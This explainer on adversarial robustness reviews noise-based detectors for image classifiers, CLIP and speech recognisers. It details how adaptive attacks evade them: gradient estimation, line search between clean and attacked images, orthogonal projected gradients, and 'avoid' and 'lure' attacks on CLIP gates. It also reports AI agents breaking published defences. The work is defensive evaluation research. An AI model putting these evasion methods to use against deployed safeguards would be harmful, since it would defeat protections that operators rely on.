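With fewer copies the score is harder to predict, but an attacker can then submit the same image until it passes. Tramèr and colleagues found an extreme case in another of the 13 defences, a randomised classifier that sometimes gave different labels to the same image. It mislabelled unaltered images with a probability of 5% to 10%. A few thousand random changes per image reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%.

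### Attackers without gradients

Real attackers often lack the classifier's weights and so cannot compute gradients, but this gives the defender limited protection because attackers can estimate gradients instead. One of the 13 defences was a network with an activation function designed to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by estimating the average slope around each image from 20,000 random changes. This reduced its accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, or from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training.

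An attacker without the weights can also attack a substitute network, as in *Beware the Black-Box*. Even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so a defense's surviving one is weak evidence that it is robust. Attackers who can query the real system many times may do much better, even if the system returns only labels.

Writing a tailored attack used to require an expert, which might have deterred some attackers. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the paper and code for each of a set of published defences and asked them to break it. Their best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. In the later conference version, a group of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of a simpler set written as exercises. The models behind these agents are now well over a year old, so current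 agents can probably break more.

### Using an adversarially trained classifier

The most promising way to strengthen the test is to combine it with a classifier that is hard to attack. Matching the logits of a clean image from another class is easy on an ordinary network but hard on an adversarially trained one, so Tramèr and colleagues expect their attack to work poorly on this combination. They leave it to the reader to find out how well the test detects attacks on such a classifier and whether a better attack exists.

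Combining defences can leave a network less robust than using one alone. After adversarial training, the network with the unusual activation function was far less robust than an ordinary network trained the same way would have been. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in several defences and attribute it to weak attacks during training.

The log-odds test avoids this problem if it only rejects images. It leaves the classifier unchanged, so any mistake that gets past the test is one the classifier would have made anyway. The test therefore cannot make the classifier less robust, although false alarms cause the system to reject some clean images. This guarantee does not hold if a corrector is added, because the corrector can replace a right label with a wrong one.

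The test might add little, however, because it relies on the log-odds curving sharply around attacked images, and adversarial training probably makes them flatter. Adversarial training also scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images and does not carry over to other kinds of attack, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

Yu and colleagues proposed pairing the noise test with a second detector, but Tramèr and colleagues broke that combination too.

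### What strong detection would imply

Tramèr's theorem gives a way to judge such claims without designing an attack. It shows that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to use.

The idea resembles a result about error-correcting codes. If a code can detect up to a certain number of errors, its valid messages must be far enough apart that the receiver can correct up to half that many by choosing the nearest valid message. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to errors.

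The theorem also has a converse, which turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input x' if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of x' a different label. Suppose x' is within ε of a clean image x on which the classifier is robust, and the detector accepts x' with a wrong label. Then every point within ε/2 of x' must have that wrong label, including the midpoint between x' and x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier makes no mistakes, so the detector can't accept a wrong label for x'. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

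If computing time does not matter, detecting attacks of a given size is thus about as hard as classifying correctly under attacks half as large. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy was 37% for a detector against attacks of size 8/255 and 39% for a classifier against attacks of size 4/255. When the attacks were twice as large, it was 32% for a detector at 16/255 and 33% for a classifier at 8/255.

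Tramèr argues that the theorem's classifier is surprising even though it is too slow to run, because nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images, which seems to require more data. The theorem's classifier needs no more data than the detector did.

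To apply the theorem to a published result, Tramèr adds up the possible errors:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − miss rate − error rate on clean images

This is a lower limit because some images may count twice, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also flags. For their WideResNet, Roth and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 0.2%, a miss rate of 0.9% and a clean error rate of 3.8% against an unaware attacker. If these figures held against every attack at 8/255, the robust accuracy would be at least 95.1%. The best classifier at 4/255 reached about 79%, so the detector would imply a breakthrough in classification.

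Their adaptive results look much more believable. For the 7-layer network, the formula gives 1 − 0.028 − 0.245 − 0.062 = 66.5%, well below 79%. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the few in Tramèr's survey whose claimed performance did not exceed that of the best classifiers. A tailored attack had already reduced its detection rate to 0%, however, so a claim that passes this check can still be false.

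It also suggests how much a test could add to the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier. Roth and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet had an accuracy of 55.2% at 8/255. A system that combines such a classifier with a test could reach a robust accuracy of up to about 79% without being a breakthrough.

### Adaptive tests of newer noise detectors

Newer detectors have produced mixed results. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a whole batch of inputs differs from clean images. One of its statistics adds Gaussian noise to each image and measures how the classifier's internal features vary across the copies. Another uses no noise and measures how spread out the batch's features are. The table shows the share of attacked batches that each statistic detected on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 4/255 and a 5% false positive rate. Each adaptive attack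 targeted the statistic in its row.

| Statistic | 10 images, PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, PGD | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Feature spread | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The noise statistic was less effective against ordinary PGD, but its performance dropped less under adaptive attack. Pooling many images helps because small anomalies add up across them. The attacker can avoid this by mixing attacked images with clean ones. When 80% of a batch of 50 was clean, the noise statistic detected 6.6% of batches even under ordinary PGD, barely more than its false positive rate.

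The adaptive attack was also limited because it added the detector's statistic to the standard PGD loss, which keeps rewarding higher confidence, much as in Roth and colleagues' own test. An attack that aimed for ordinary features might evade detection more often, so the high detection rates are best treated as upper limits.

*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports a better outcome for the defender, but for a model that predicts future video frames to help a robot choose its actions. The detector checks the model's own predictions at small noise levels, and it reached an AUROC of 1.00 against the stronger attacks. An adaptive attacker could push the AUROC below 0.5, but the attack then no longer damaged the predicted frames. The attacker optimised a weighted sum of damage and evasion, similar to the one Kalita and Singh used, so an attacker with a different objective might still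 achieve both.

Some newer papers include no adaptive attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report an average detection rate of 94.8% on medical images, at a false positive rate of 3.0%. They argue that evading their detector is as hard as making an attack that resists noise, and list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among its strengths. But the attacks on the closely related log-odds test did resist noise.

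Their standard attacks were also easy to detect. Each iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed, leaving the image just past the decision boundary, where weak noise can easily reverse the label. They also discarded failed attacks. When they included these for one network on chest X-rays, the detection rate was 86.1%. Missing a failed attack does no harm, but the difference shows how much the choice of images can affect the result.

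### A checklist for published claims

*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, verifying that the attack stays within its limits, and reporting how often it succeeds. These questions apply that advice to noise tests:

1. Did the attack target everything the detector measures? For the log-odds test, this means confidence as well as stability under noise. Standard attack software is not a substitute. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard set of attacks succeeded on 52% of CIFAR-100 images, and a tailored attack on more than 85%.

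2. Does the defence fail when the budget is very large? An attacker who can turn every image grey should always win. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one paper's attacks left some accuracy even at a budget of 0.5 on handwritten digits, which showed that the attacks were too weak.

3. How hard did the attacker try? The paper on the unusual activation function used only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted from a new random point. Restarting can often lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. If gradients are unreliable, the evaluation should also include attacks that do not need them.

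4. Did the attack stay within its budget? The same 2024 re-evaluation describes a bug that let the changes grow to k × 8/255 after k stages. With three stages, the attacker would have had three times the intended budget.

5. On how many images did the attacker get a wrong label accepted? This number accounts for both failed attacks and missed ones.

6. What was the false positive rate in the same experiment? If it is 5% and the test detects 5% of attacks, the defender would do as well by flagging images at random.

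7. What robust accuracy does the claim imply? If the formula gives a figure far above that of the best classifier at half the budget, the attack was probably too weak.

8. Has anyone else tried to break the detector? Tramèr and colleagues obtained code for all 13 defences, and almost all of the original papers had already included an adaptive attack. Every defence proved weaker than its paper had claimed.

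## Adding a test of distance to the decision boundary

An attacker can evade a softmax-change test by moving the image deep into the wrong class. If the boundary is flat and the noise has s = 0.1, the label changes on 2.3% of noisy copies of an image 0.2 beyond the boundary, but on fewer than one in a million when the image is 0.5 beyond it. At that distance, the wrong label is more stable under noise than the right label of many clean photographs.

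Yu and colleagues therefore added a second test, which flags images that seem too far from the boundary. In their experiments, the two tests together caught many attacks that the noise test alone missed. Tramèr and colleagues later evaded both tests on almost every image.

### Region-based classification

An earlier defence had the same weakness. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) labelled an image by majority vote over the classifier's labels for random points around it. They had first used Carlini-Wagner attacks to make adversarial examples from a handwritten 0, targeting each of the nine other digits, and classified 10,000 random points around each example. For most of the examples, the classifier labelled the majority of these points 0.

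Their classifier draws 1,000 points from a cube centred on the image. They chose the largest cube that did not reduce accuracy on clean validation images, which let each pixel value change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. The vote among these points reduced the success rate of the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

Cao and Gong also tested an attacker who knew about the vote. The attacker took an ordinary adversarial example and extended the change in the same direction to move farther from the boundary. On MNIST, this succeeded most often, 64% of the time, when the change was twice its original size. They concluded that the defence was robust, but the attack never optimised for the vote.

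He, Li and Song (2018) did optimise for it in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*. Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel 20 points at once: the image itself and 19 copies, each shifted in a different fixed direction. The table shows accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with lengths converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Images | Average length of the change | Ordinary classifier | Region-based classifier |
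|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 96% | 93% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.18 | 0% | 71% |
| One gradient step, 8/255 | 1.74 | 17% | 16% |
| He and colleagues' attack | 0.25 | 0% | 5% |

On MNIST, the new attack reduced the region-based classifier's accuracy to 1%. It changed the images only slightly more than the Carlini-Wagner attack does, and it optimised over 20 points even though the classifier takes a vote over 100. The vote also gave no protection against a crude one-step attack at the usual limit on perturbation size, so its good results came from testing on attacks that stop just across the decision boundary.

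### Evading the softmax-change test

Yu and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in their own noise test. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using a loss with two parts. One part pushed the image towards a chosen wrong class, and the other was the average softmax change Δ over random noise draws.

To keep Δ low, their attack targeted the clean image's softmax vector with two entries swapped, rather than complete certainty in the wrong class. If a classifier gives a picture 0.876 for "cat", 0.118 for "dog" and 0.006 for "truck", the target is 0.118, 0.876 and 0.006.

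When the attack ignored the noise, Δ stayed high enough to separate attacked images from clean ones perfectly. When the attack included Δ in its loss, the attacked images' Δ values began to overlap with those of clean images after about 100 steps, then fell below them.

### Counting the steps to another label

Random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, but attacks easily do. The second test relies on this difference. A clean image is close to the decision boundary in a few directions and far from it in most, while an attacked image that has moved deep into the wrong class should be far from the boundary in every direction.

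To measure an incoming image's distance to the decision boundary, the defender attacks the image and counts the gradient steps until its label changes. Yu and colleagues use two counts, one for reaching a specific other class and one for reaching any other class. They flag the image if either count or Δ is too high.

On ImageNet, the attack towards a particular class uses a step size of 0.005 and stops after 200 steps. The attack towards any class uses a step size of 0.2 and stops after 1,000 steps. Both attacks can change each pixel value by at most 0.03.

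The tests place conflicting demands on the attacker. Moving an image away from the boundary makes its label more stable under noise but increases the step count, while moving it back does the reverse. In the experiment above, the step count of attacked images began to rise above that of clean images at about the point where Δ stopped separating the two. Tramèr and colleagues note that such a check would also have stopped the attack that defeated region-based classification.

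### Results against an attacker who knows both tests

To attack the full detector, Yu and colleagues minimised a sum of four terms:

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

Minimizing L₁ produces the wrong label, and L₂ is the average softmax change. L₃ is low if one gradient step towards another class, chosen at random, nearly reaches that class. L₄ is low if one step away from the predicted class changes the label. They set λ to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, so that nearly every attack fooled the classifier.

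The perturbation budget was 0.1 in L∞, about three times the usual 8/255, and perturbations of that size are often visible. The table shows detection rates on ImageNet with a ResNet-101, at a false positive rate of 20%. The learning rate controls how far the attack moves at each step.

| Loss for the wrong label | Learning rate | Noise alone | Steps to a particular class | Steps to any class | Combined |
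|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 15.4% | 68.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 71.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% |

At a false positive rate of 20%, noise alone caught as few as 6.6% of attacks, while the combination always caught at least 49.0%. In some rows a single test caught more than the combination, which needs stricter thresholds on each measurement to keep the same total false positive rate. At a rate of 10%, the combination's worst result was 26.4%. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of attacks designed to evade it, even at the 20% rate.

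The results were weaker on CIFAR-10. The combination's worst detection rate was 37.4% at 20% false positives and 18.7% at 10%, compared with 1.2% and 0.7% for noise alone. Counting the steps to any class detected none of the attacks. Yu and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 fits neither of their assumptions well, because their network tolerated little noise and clean images in fewer dimensions tend to be farther from the boundary. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold.

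### Unaware attackers and running time

Against attackers who ignored the detector, the combination did much better. These are the detection rates on ImageNet at a 5% false positive rate:

| Budget | Attack | Feature squeezing | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | PGD | 66.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.03 | Carlini-Wagner loss | 30.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.1 | PGD | 57.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner loss | 1.4% | 57.0% |

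The detector took about 5.0 seconds per clean image on ImageNet and 5.6 seconds on CIFAR-10. At five seconds each, a million clean images would take about 58 days on one machine like theirs. Counting the steps to any class took more than 90% of the time, because the threshold on this count has to be high to avoid false alarms on clean images. This test caught few of the targeted attacks in the main experiments, but Yu and colleagues keep it because it helps against untargeted attacks.

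### Images that pass both tests

The detector can stop an attacker who knows how it works only if no misclassified image is both stable under noise and close enough to the boundary. Clean images have both properties. If the boundary is flat, a misclassified image could have both too, since it would behave just like a clean image at the same distance on the other side.

Tramèr and colleagues searched for such images directly. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make a confident adversarial image x', then looked along the straight line between it and the original x:

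x_β = x + β(x' − x), with β between 0 and 1

At β = 0 the image is the original, and at β = 1 it is the confident adversarial image. They first tried 1,000 values of β for each image, which took several minutes because the detector runs its own attack for each value. The search sometimes failed because the only suitable values were below 0.0001.

A binary search was faster and more precise. The attacker starts in the middle of the line and runs the detector:

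- If the image is stable under noise but needs too many steps, the attacker moves it closer to the boundary.
- If it needs few steps but is unstable, the attacker moves it away from the boundary.
- If it fails both tests, the attacker makes a new x' and starts again.
- If it passes both, the attack has succeeded.

The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images. The attack stayed within the budget that Yu and colleagues used.

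Some of these successes may depend on very small changes to pixel values. With a budget of 0.1, a β below 0.0001 changes each value by less than 0.00001. An ordinary image file stores values in steps of about 0.004, so saving such an image would restore the original. The paper does not report how many attacks needed changes this small, so the effect on the success rate is unknown.

### Why the four-part loss failed

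Tramèr and colleagues doubted from the start that gradient descent could minimise all four terms together. Only L₁ had an adjustable weight, and they suspected that L₁ dominated the rest. L₃ and L₄ also relied on approximate gradients, which can be unreliable when the function is far from smooth.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe a general problem with summed losses, which they call "perturbation waste". The attack can use up its perturbation budget improving one term far more than necessary while another constraint remains unmet. There may be no fixed set of weights that works, because the balance that suits the start of an attack can be wrong near its end.

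The ImageNet results look like a case of this. In the third row of the table, the noise test flagged 6.6% of attacked images but 20% of clean ones, so the attack had made many images more stable than they needed to be. The step count flagged 72.4% of the same attacked images. Yu and colleagues took this pattern as evidence of a fundamental trade-off, but an attack that overshoots one target would also produce it. The line search showed that better images existed.

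Bryniarski and colleagues avoid the waste by working on one constraint at a time. Until the classifier is fooled, the attack follows the classifier's gradient after removing the part that lies along the detector's gradient. Once the classifier is fooled, the attack follows the detector's gradient after removing the part that lies along the classifier's. Against four other detectors, the attack reduced the accuracy of every protected classifier to 0%, with detection AUROCs below 0.5. The original evaluation of one of those detectors had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the new attack reached 100% with the same budget. Withstanding an attack on a summed loss is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

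### Why the step count is a poor measure of distance

A step count measures distance only if the steps have a consistent length. Standard L∞ PGD ensures this by using only the sign of the gradient. This detector's code used the raw gradient instead, both in the evaluation attack and in the step count. The detector's creators told Tramèr and colleagues that they had intended this.

The length of the raw gradient depends on the classifier's confidence. With two classes, an attack that lowers the probability of the predicted class y takes steps of this length:

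step length = step size × (1 − p_y(x)) × length of the gradient of the logit gap

As p_y approaches 1, the steps shrink towards zero. An attack towards a particular class does not slow down in this way, because its loss depends on the probability of that class, which starts near zero. Here are two invented images at the same distance from a flat boundary, with the step sizes that Yu and colleagues used on ImageNet:

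| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 2 | 12 |
| Length of the gap's gradient | 10 | 60 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Steps away from the predicted class, size 0.2 | 1 | about 230 |
| Steps towards the other class, size 0.005 | 6 | 1 |

The two counts rank the images in opposite orders. With signed steps and gradients that point in the same direction, both images would need the same number of steps. The first count also explains the failure on CIFAR-10, where Yu and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence on clean images was so high that changing their labels took too many steps. A threshold high enough to pass those images also passed every attacked image.

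The raw gradient weakened the evaluation too. Against the unaware attackers with a budget of 0.1, at a 10% false positive rate, 8.5% of PGD examples evaded the detector, compared with 32.2% for the Carlini-Wagner loss. The two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues found the gap suspicious, and it led them to discover the missing sign. The gradient of the PGD loss can vary from 1 to 0.00001 or less, while that of the Carlini-Wagner loss is much steadier.

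Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have been stronger with signed steps, though they did not test this. Even then, an attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, as *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) points out. A high count may come from a search that missed a nearby boundary.

### What survives of the idea

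Distance to the boundary is a useful second measurement against attackers who don't know about the defense, and the defender should check for values that are too low as well as too high. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) flag images that need too few attack steps to cross the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, counting the steps of the basic iterative method separated Carlini-Wagner examples from clean images with an AUROC of 0.998. For examples from a one-step attack, which doesn't stop at the boundary, the AUROC was 0.71.

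Measuring the size of the change avoids the problem of uneven steps. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, run a second Carlini-Wagner attack on the incoming image and measure how far the attack moves it. They prove, under some assumptions, that this distance separates clean images from Carlini-Wagner examples perfectly in the limit as the first attack runs longer. Once the first attack is within a small distance of the boundary point it converges to, the second stays within three times that distance of the same point, whereas a clean image has to move much farther. Detection therefore becomes easier as the attacker gets better at minimising the change. They do not claim that the method resists attackers who know about it.

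An attacker who knows the normal range of distances can aim for it. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the confidence parameter κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0 to 8 increased the average step count on CIFAR-10 from 1.4 to 34. The count has no gradient, but this gives little protection because the line search needs no gradient from the detector. Zhao and colleagues, however, consider a direct attack on the count infeasible without one.

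Their more promising result combines the step count with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. At κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 72% of images without the detector and on none with it. Raising κ made the required changes too large for the budget, and the attack never succeeded more than 3% of the time. This makes sense because a robust classifier leaves the attacker little room to move beyond the boundary. But the experiment adapted the attack only by raising κ, so it needs to be repeated with an attack that searches for images that pass the detector.

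More detailed measurements of the region around an input might be harder to imitate than a single distance. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that sampling nearby points is likely to work better than using only the distance to the boundary. He et al. had already tried something similar on CIFAR-10, where they measured the distance to the boundary in 1,000 random directions, recorded which classes lay beyond it, and trained a small neural network on the results.

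This network distinguished clean images from the examples that had evaded region-based classification, with an accuracy of at least 90.4% on MNIST and 96.4% on CIFAR-10, using the better of two classifiers for each dataset. Its training data included such examples. On MNIST, a version trained only on ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples missed 74.1% of those that had evaded region-based classification. The measurements took up to about 70 seconds per image. He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could also imitate the surroundings of a clean image.

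## Using noise tests with image-text, speech and language models

A noise test needs a way to disturb the input slightly and a way to measure how much the output changes. For an image classifier, the defender adds noise to the pixels and compares logits or softmax values. Other models call for other choices:

| Model | What the defender alters | What the defender compares |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, which matches images to text | Pixel values | Feature vectors |
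| Speech recogniser | The audio or the model's logits | Predicted words or transcripts |
| Text classifier | Words or whole sentences | Class scores |
| Language model | The prompt | The model's responses |

### Feature drift in CLIP

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One of its two networks turns an image into a feature vector φ(x), and the other turns a caption such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector t_k of the same length. To classify images, the user writes one caption per class, and CLIP picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Dividing these similarities by a temperature T, typically 0.01, gives the logits:

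f_k(x) = cos(φ(x), t_k) / T

The log-odds test could therefore run on CLIP. If noise lowers the similarity to the predicted caption by 0.02 and leaves the others unchanged, the log-odds of every other caption rise by 2. But the defender would need a new μ_{y,z} and σ_{y,z} for every pair of captions each time the user changed them. It is simpler to measure how far noise moves the feature vector, which does not depend on the captions:

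drift(x, η) = ‖φ(x + η) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

The drawback is that drift ignores direction. Features can move a long way without getting closer to any other caption.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured drift on 100 images from each of 16 datasets, before and after a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. Under weak uniform noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, the attacked images drifted less than the clean ones, which they call "false stability". A detector that flags high drift would tend to flag the clean images and miss the attacked ones, so theirs flags low drift.

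Their explanation starts from a first-order approximation. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, weak noise moves the features by about Jη. For independent noise with zero mean, this gives

E‖φ(x + η) − φ(x)‖² ≈ s² · (sum of the squared entries of J)

Xing and colleagues argue that PGD moves the image along the few directions in which the features change fastest, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. But the same is true of noise added to a clean image. For the attacked image to drift less, the entries of J have to be smaller at the attacked image than at the clean one, which doesn't follow from their argument.

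Their defence adds uniform noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measures how far its features drift. If the drift is below 0.2, the defence runs a counterattack, which uses PGD to push the features as far as possible from their starting point and needs no label. Under a 1/255 attack, the defence raised average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. Under a 4/255 attack, it raised accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. In all these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence.

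### The reversal under strong noise

In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan reported in *Beyond False Stability* that attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. They increased the noise step by step on eight datasets, including pictures of pets, cars and textures. They found the same reversal with Gaussian noise, with changes of colour and geometry, and with attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

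They suggest that an attack moves an image's features into a small region away from those of ordinary images. Weak noise leaves the features inside this region, while strong noise pushes them out. Supporting this, they found that the features of attacked images moved closer to those of noisy clean images as the noise increased.

These noise strengths are consistent with results on ordinary classifiers. Malik and colleagues settled on uniform noise of up to 24/255, which has a standard deviation of s = 0.054, close to the s = 0.05 at which the log-odds test worked well on CIFAR-10. The weak noise of 4/255 corresponds to s = 0.009, and Kalita and Singh found that PGD images on CIFAR-10 could be more stable than clean ones at s = 0.01. False stability may therefore be a general effect of weak noise rather than specific to CLIP, although these experiments differ in image size and in what they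 measure.

Strong noise can also restore the right label. Without a defence, CLIP classified 76.1% of clean images correctly and 0.01% of attacked ones. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised accuracy on attacked images to 60.5%. Noise at the level of the attack, 4/255, had almost no effect.

### Using drift to decide when to defend

Defences that change the image or its features usually reduce accuracy on clean images, so Malik and colleagues use drift to decide when to apply one. They add noise of up to 24/255, run CLIP's image network once more, and apply the defence only if the features move by more than 0.85. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the original image. They do not divide the distance by the length of the original vector.

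The table shows what the gate did for the counterattack of Xing and colleagues, averaged over the eight datasets, with 100-step PGD at 4/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% | 38.1% |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Counterattack if drift is low under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Counterattack if drift is high under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

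The strong-noise gate triggered the counterattack on just under 10% of clean images, versus more than 25% for the weak-noise gate. A 10% false positive rate would be high for a detector that rejects images, but it does less harm here because CLIP often still labels images correctly after the counterattack, so clean accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy under attack was only 1.3 points lower than when every image got the counterattack, so the gate can't have missed many attacks that the counterattack would have corrected.

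The average in the last column gives clean and attacked images equal weight, as if half of all inputs were attacks. With the figures above, the strong-noise gate improves overall accuracy only if more than about 4% of inputs are attacks, and the weak-noise gate only if more than about 17% are.

The second defence averages the features of ten noisy copies and moves the original features towards that average, or past it. According to the paper's abstract, gating this method raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 73.2%, but those figures match the results for another defence, which adjusts the captions for each image and which the researchers combined with the gated counterattack. In the detailed results, the feature-averaging method's best average was 65.1% without the gate and 72.8% with it. The gate improved accuracy by about five points in the first pair of figures and about eight in the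 second.

On ImageNet and four variants, the average rose from 56.1% to 66.2% for the counterattack and from 62.1% to 67.6% for the averaging method. Malik and colleagues had chosen the noise and the threshold to maximise average accuracy on the eight datasets, so the ImageNet results are a useful check that the settings also work on other datasets.

### CLIP models trained on adversarial examples

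The gate does not work on every version of CLIP. On FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, two versions trained on adversarial examples, clean and attacked images drifted by about the same amount at every noise strength. Xing and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training made CLIP's features very insensitive to small pixel changes, so they used the original CLIP to measure drift even when defending a retrained version.

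These results support the earlier concern that a noise test may add little to an adversarially trained classifier. The retrained models offer some protection themselves. Without a gate, DeltaCLIP-L correctly classified 49.9% of attacked images on the eight datasets, and FARE 25.9%.

### Attackers who know the CLIP defence

Malik and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about the gate, and they make their adversarial examples against CLIP alone. They justify this on the grounds that the gate only detects attacks and the defences then work on the original image. This is a weak reason, because an attacker who keeps the drift below 0.85 switches the defence off. Drift has a gradient, so an attacker could use PGD to try to lower its average over many noise draws while also changing the label. It is an open question whether PGD can do both within a perturbation limit of 4/255.

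Tests of two related defences are not encouraging. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, make five copies of an image by mirroring it and rotating it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. They compute how the features differ between the original and each copy. On attacked images, these five differences tend to point the same way, while on clean images they scatter. The statistic is the average cosine similarity between each difference d_i and their mean d̄:

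c = (1/5) Σ_i cos(d_i, d̄)

If c exceeds 0.85, the defence shifts the features along the mean difference before choosing a caption. Across 13 datasets, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0.1% to 80.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 62.6% to 60.2%.

Accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. Su and Balogh traced this to untargeted PGD, which pushes the features directly away from the true class, so reversing the push points back to it. When they raised the budget to 127.5/255, accuracy rose to 88.7% on six datasets. An attacker with that budget could turn every image uniformly grey, so the result shows that the attack was badly suited to testing this defence. A targeted attack at 4/255, which does not use the true label, lowered accuracy to 35.4%.

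They also designed two attacks with full knowledge of the defence. The "avoid" attack tries to keep c low so that the correction does not run. The "lure" attack makes it run on purpose and looks for an image that CLIP still mislabels afterwards. They tested similar pairs of attacks on their own defence and on the counterattack of Xing and colleagues, with these average accuracies on six datasets:

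| Defence | PGD | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterattack (Xing and colleagues) | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Feature correction (Su and Balogh) | 76.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% |

The lure attack was stronger in both cases. An attacker has to evade a detector that rejects images, but if the detector triggers a correction instead, the attacker can also let it flag the image and then defeat the correction. The strong-noise gate can be attacked in the same two ways, so an adaptive test of it should include both.

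Attacking Su and Balogh's defence takes 0.65 seconds per image rather than 0.15. They count this as an advantage, but an extra half second would hardly deter an attacker. Their defence is fast. It classified 1,000 images in 18 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLIP alone, 21 seconds with the counterattack and 916 seconds with the defence that adjusts the captions.

### Adding noise to speech

A speech recording is a list of numbers, so a defender can add noise to it as to an image. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this for a network that recognises single spoken words, such as "yes" and "no". Their detector adds uniform noise of up to 50 units, then 100, then 150, and so on until the predicted word changes. The noise level at that point is the score, and a low score suggests an attack. This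 score is similar to the persistence that Bell and colleagues measured on images.

With audio, the defender can also choose the frequency of the noise. Most information in speech is at low frequencies, while the attacker's changes spread over the whole range. Rajaratnam and Kalita ran the test with unfiltered noise and with noise confined to each of four frequency bands, then trained a set of decision trees on the five scores.

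| Noise | Share of attacks detected | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 93.1% | 89.8% |
| 0–2,000 Hz | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 91.5% | 82.0% |
| All five scores combined | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The last column looks good because almost half of the test recordings were attacks (856 attacks and 900 clean recordings). The combined detector's figures imply about 72 false alarms, a false positive rate of 8%. At that rate, if one recording in a thousand were an attack, only about 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

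The network has to run once at each noise level until the label changes. Clean recordings take the longest because their labels change only at higher noise levels. Raising the noise in larger steps saves time but makes the score less precise.

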